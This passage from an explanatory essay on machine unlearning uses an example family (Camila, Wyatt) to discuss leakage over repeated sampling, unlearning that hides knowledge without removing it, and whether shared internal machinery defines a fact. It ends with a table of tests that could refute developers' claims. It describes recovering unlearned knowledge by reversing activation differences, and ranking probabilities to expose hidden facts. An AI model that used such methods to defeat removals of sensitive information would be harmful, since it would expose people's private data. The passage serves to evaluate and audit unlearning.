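This calculation is exact because each new attempt at the same question is an independent draw from the same probabilities. The same kind of calculation was only a rough guide for reworded questions, because similar wordings tend to succeed or fail together.

*Leak@k* (2025), named after its measure of leakage over k attempts, criticises earlier work for averaging over attempts. An average over attempts, like one over reworded questions, does not show whether a few facts leak every time or many leak occasionally, and Camila needs to know how often her fact leaks.

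A leak can also become more likely partway through an answer. In an example from *Leak@k*, the sensitive answer begins with the digit "1". Once the model produces that digit, it assigns much higher probability to the next parts, "3" and "years". A small probability of the first token can therefore lead to a whole answer that the model usually doesn't give.

One remedy is to train the model to vary its answers less. *Leak@k* objects that good unlearning should keep the variety and ensure that the sensitive words never come up. Reducing variety may also only hide the knowledge better. If the model now answers "I don't know" every time but still ranks "Wyatt" far above every other boy's name, a tester who can see the probabilities will find the name.

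Repeated sampling also needs a comparison with a model that was never trained on facts about the family. Wyatt is a fairly common name, so that model would produce it by chance now and then. One appearance in 10,000 attempts is therefore not evidence of hidden knowledge, but 300 would be strong evidence unless the comparison model produced the name about as often.

### Could shared machinery define the same fact?

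If researchers can see which parts of a model produce an answer, they might use those parts to define what counts as the same piece of knowledge. Two statements would express one fact, for a given model, if the same parts produced both. Researchers could then measure this instead of arguing at length about meaning, and developers could estimate what else a single removal is likely to affect.

The best evidence for the idea comes from multilingual models, which seem to work in three stages. The early layers process the words, the middle layers represent ideas largely independently of language, and the last layers put the answer into words. Xiang and colleagues compared the layers of their models before and after unlearning. The shared representations in the early and middle layers were largely intact, and most of the change was in the later layers.

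They then computed the overall difference between the models' internal activity before and after unlearning, and used it to reverse the effect without retraining. This recovered 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, and a correction derived from one language also worked in others. The English and Spanish versions of the fact about Wyatt therefore seem to share something that unlearning left mostly intact. These models had learned the facts in extra training, like the made-up birthdays that Deeb and Roger seem to have removed permanently. But the main unlearning method here was different, since it trained the models to answer "I don't know", which is more likely to hide knowledge without removing it.

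But the result depends on which layer one examines. The English and Spanish statements would count as one piece of knowledge in the middle layers but as two in the last layers. Somebody would have to choose the layer, and that choice would raise the argument about meaning again.

Two facts can also depend on the same part of a model without being the same piece of knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion to the Anthropic study, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" to the output both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who removed everything that depended on this neuron to make the model forget the program would also damage its knowledge of the Bible.

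A stricter rule could require two statements to share most of their parts. It would still split single facts, because a model can recall one fact by several paths. Hochman and colleagues found a second path to the same answer in about four fifths of cases, and the companion study also describes several paths, spread over many neurons. Under this rule, "Camila's child is Wyatt" could count as two pieces of knowledge when the model reaches it by two paths, even though the words and meaning are the same.

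The neurons on these paths mostly represent ideas related to the fact, and some remain when others are disrupted. When the researchers interfered with the neurons that help a model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead, according to 凤凰网. It had apparently kept the information that the author was a famous Latin American writer. Similarly, a model that has lost Wyatt might name another boy in the family. That false answer would still show that the model connects Camila with a son.

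The most serious objection is that the rule would make Camila's rights depend on engineering. Two companies that received the same request might owe her different things because their models stored the fact differently, and further training could change what each owed. Shared machinery is better used to plan a removal than to define one. Developers can use it to check whether two languages need separate treatment, or whether removing one fact will harm another.

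### Claims that a test could refute

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that the field cannot yet certify that any deployed unlearning has removed knowledge rather than hidden it. Deeb and Roger say that safety may not require removal if the information is hard enough to access. A company that only wants to keep a fact out of ordinary conversations can say so, and then needs to test only those conversations.

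A company that claims more should say in advance what would disprove the claim and which models it will compare the result with. Where the table calls for a large model that was never trained on the material, the company will usually have to use a substitute.

| The developer's claim | Comparison model | Test | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| String: the model can no longer recite this passage | One that never trained on the passage or near copies of it | Give it many openings, sample many continuations, and count near copies as well as exact ones | It reproduces the passage more often or more closely than the comparison model |
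| Fact: the model no longer knows this, however people state it | The original model, and one that never learned the fact | Ask repeatedly in different wordings and languages and from both ends; rank the possible answers; retrain on other removed facts and ask again | It gives or ranks the right answer clearly better than the untaught model, before or after the retraining |
| Implied fact: nobody can work the fact out from what the model still knows | The original model, and one that learned neither the fact nor a minimal deletion set of supporting facts | Test the supporting facts one by one, then ask questions that take several steps | Every fact in one sufficient set survives, or the model draws the conclusion more often than the untaught model |
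| Ability: the model can no longer do this kind of task | One that never acquired the ability | Set new tasks with a stated amount of help, then give both models the same further training | It does better on the new tasks, or regains the ability clearly faster |
| Data influence: these documents no longer affect the model | Several models retrained without the documents | Compare behaviour on the documents, on related facts and on new tasks that draw on the same skills | It differs from the retrained models by more than the stated tolerance, whether it knows too much or too little |
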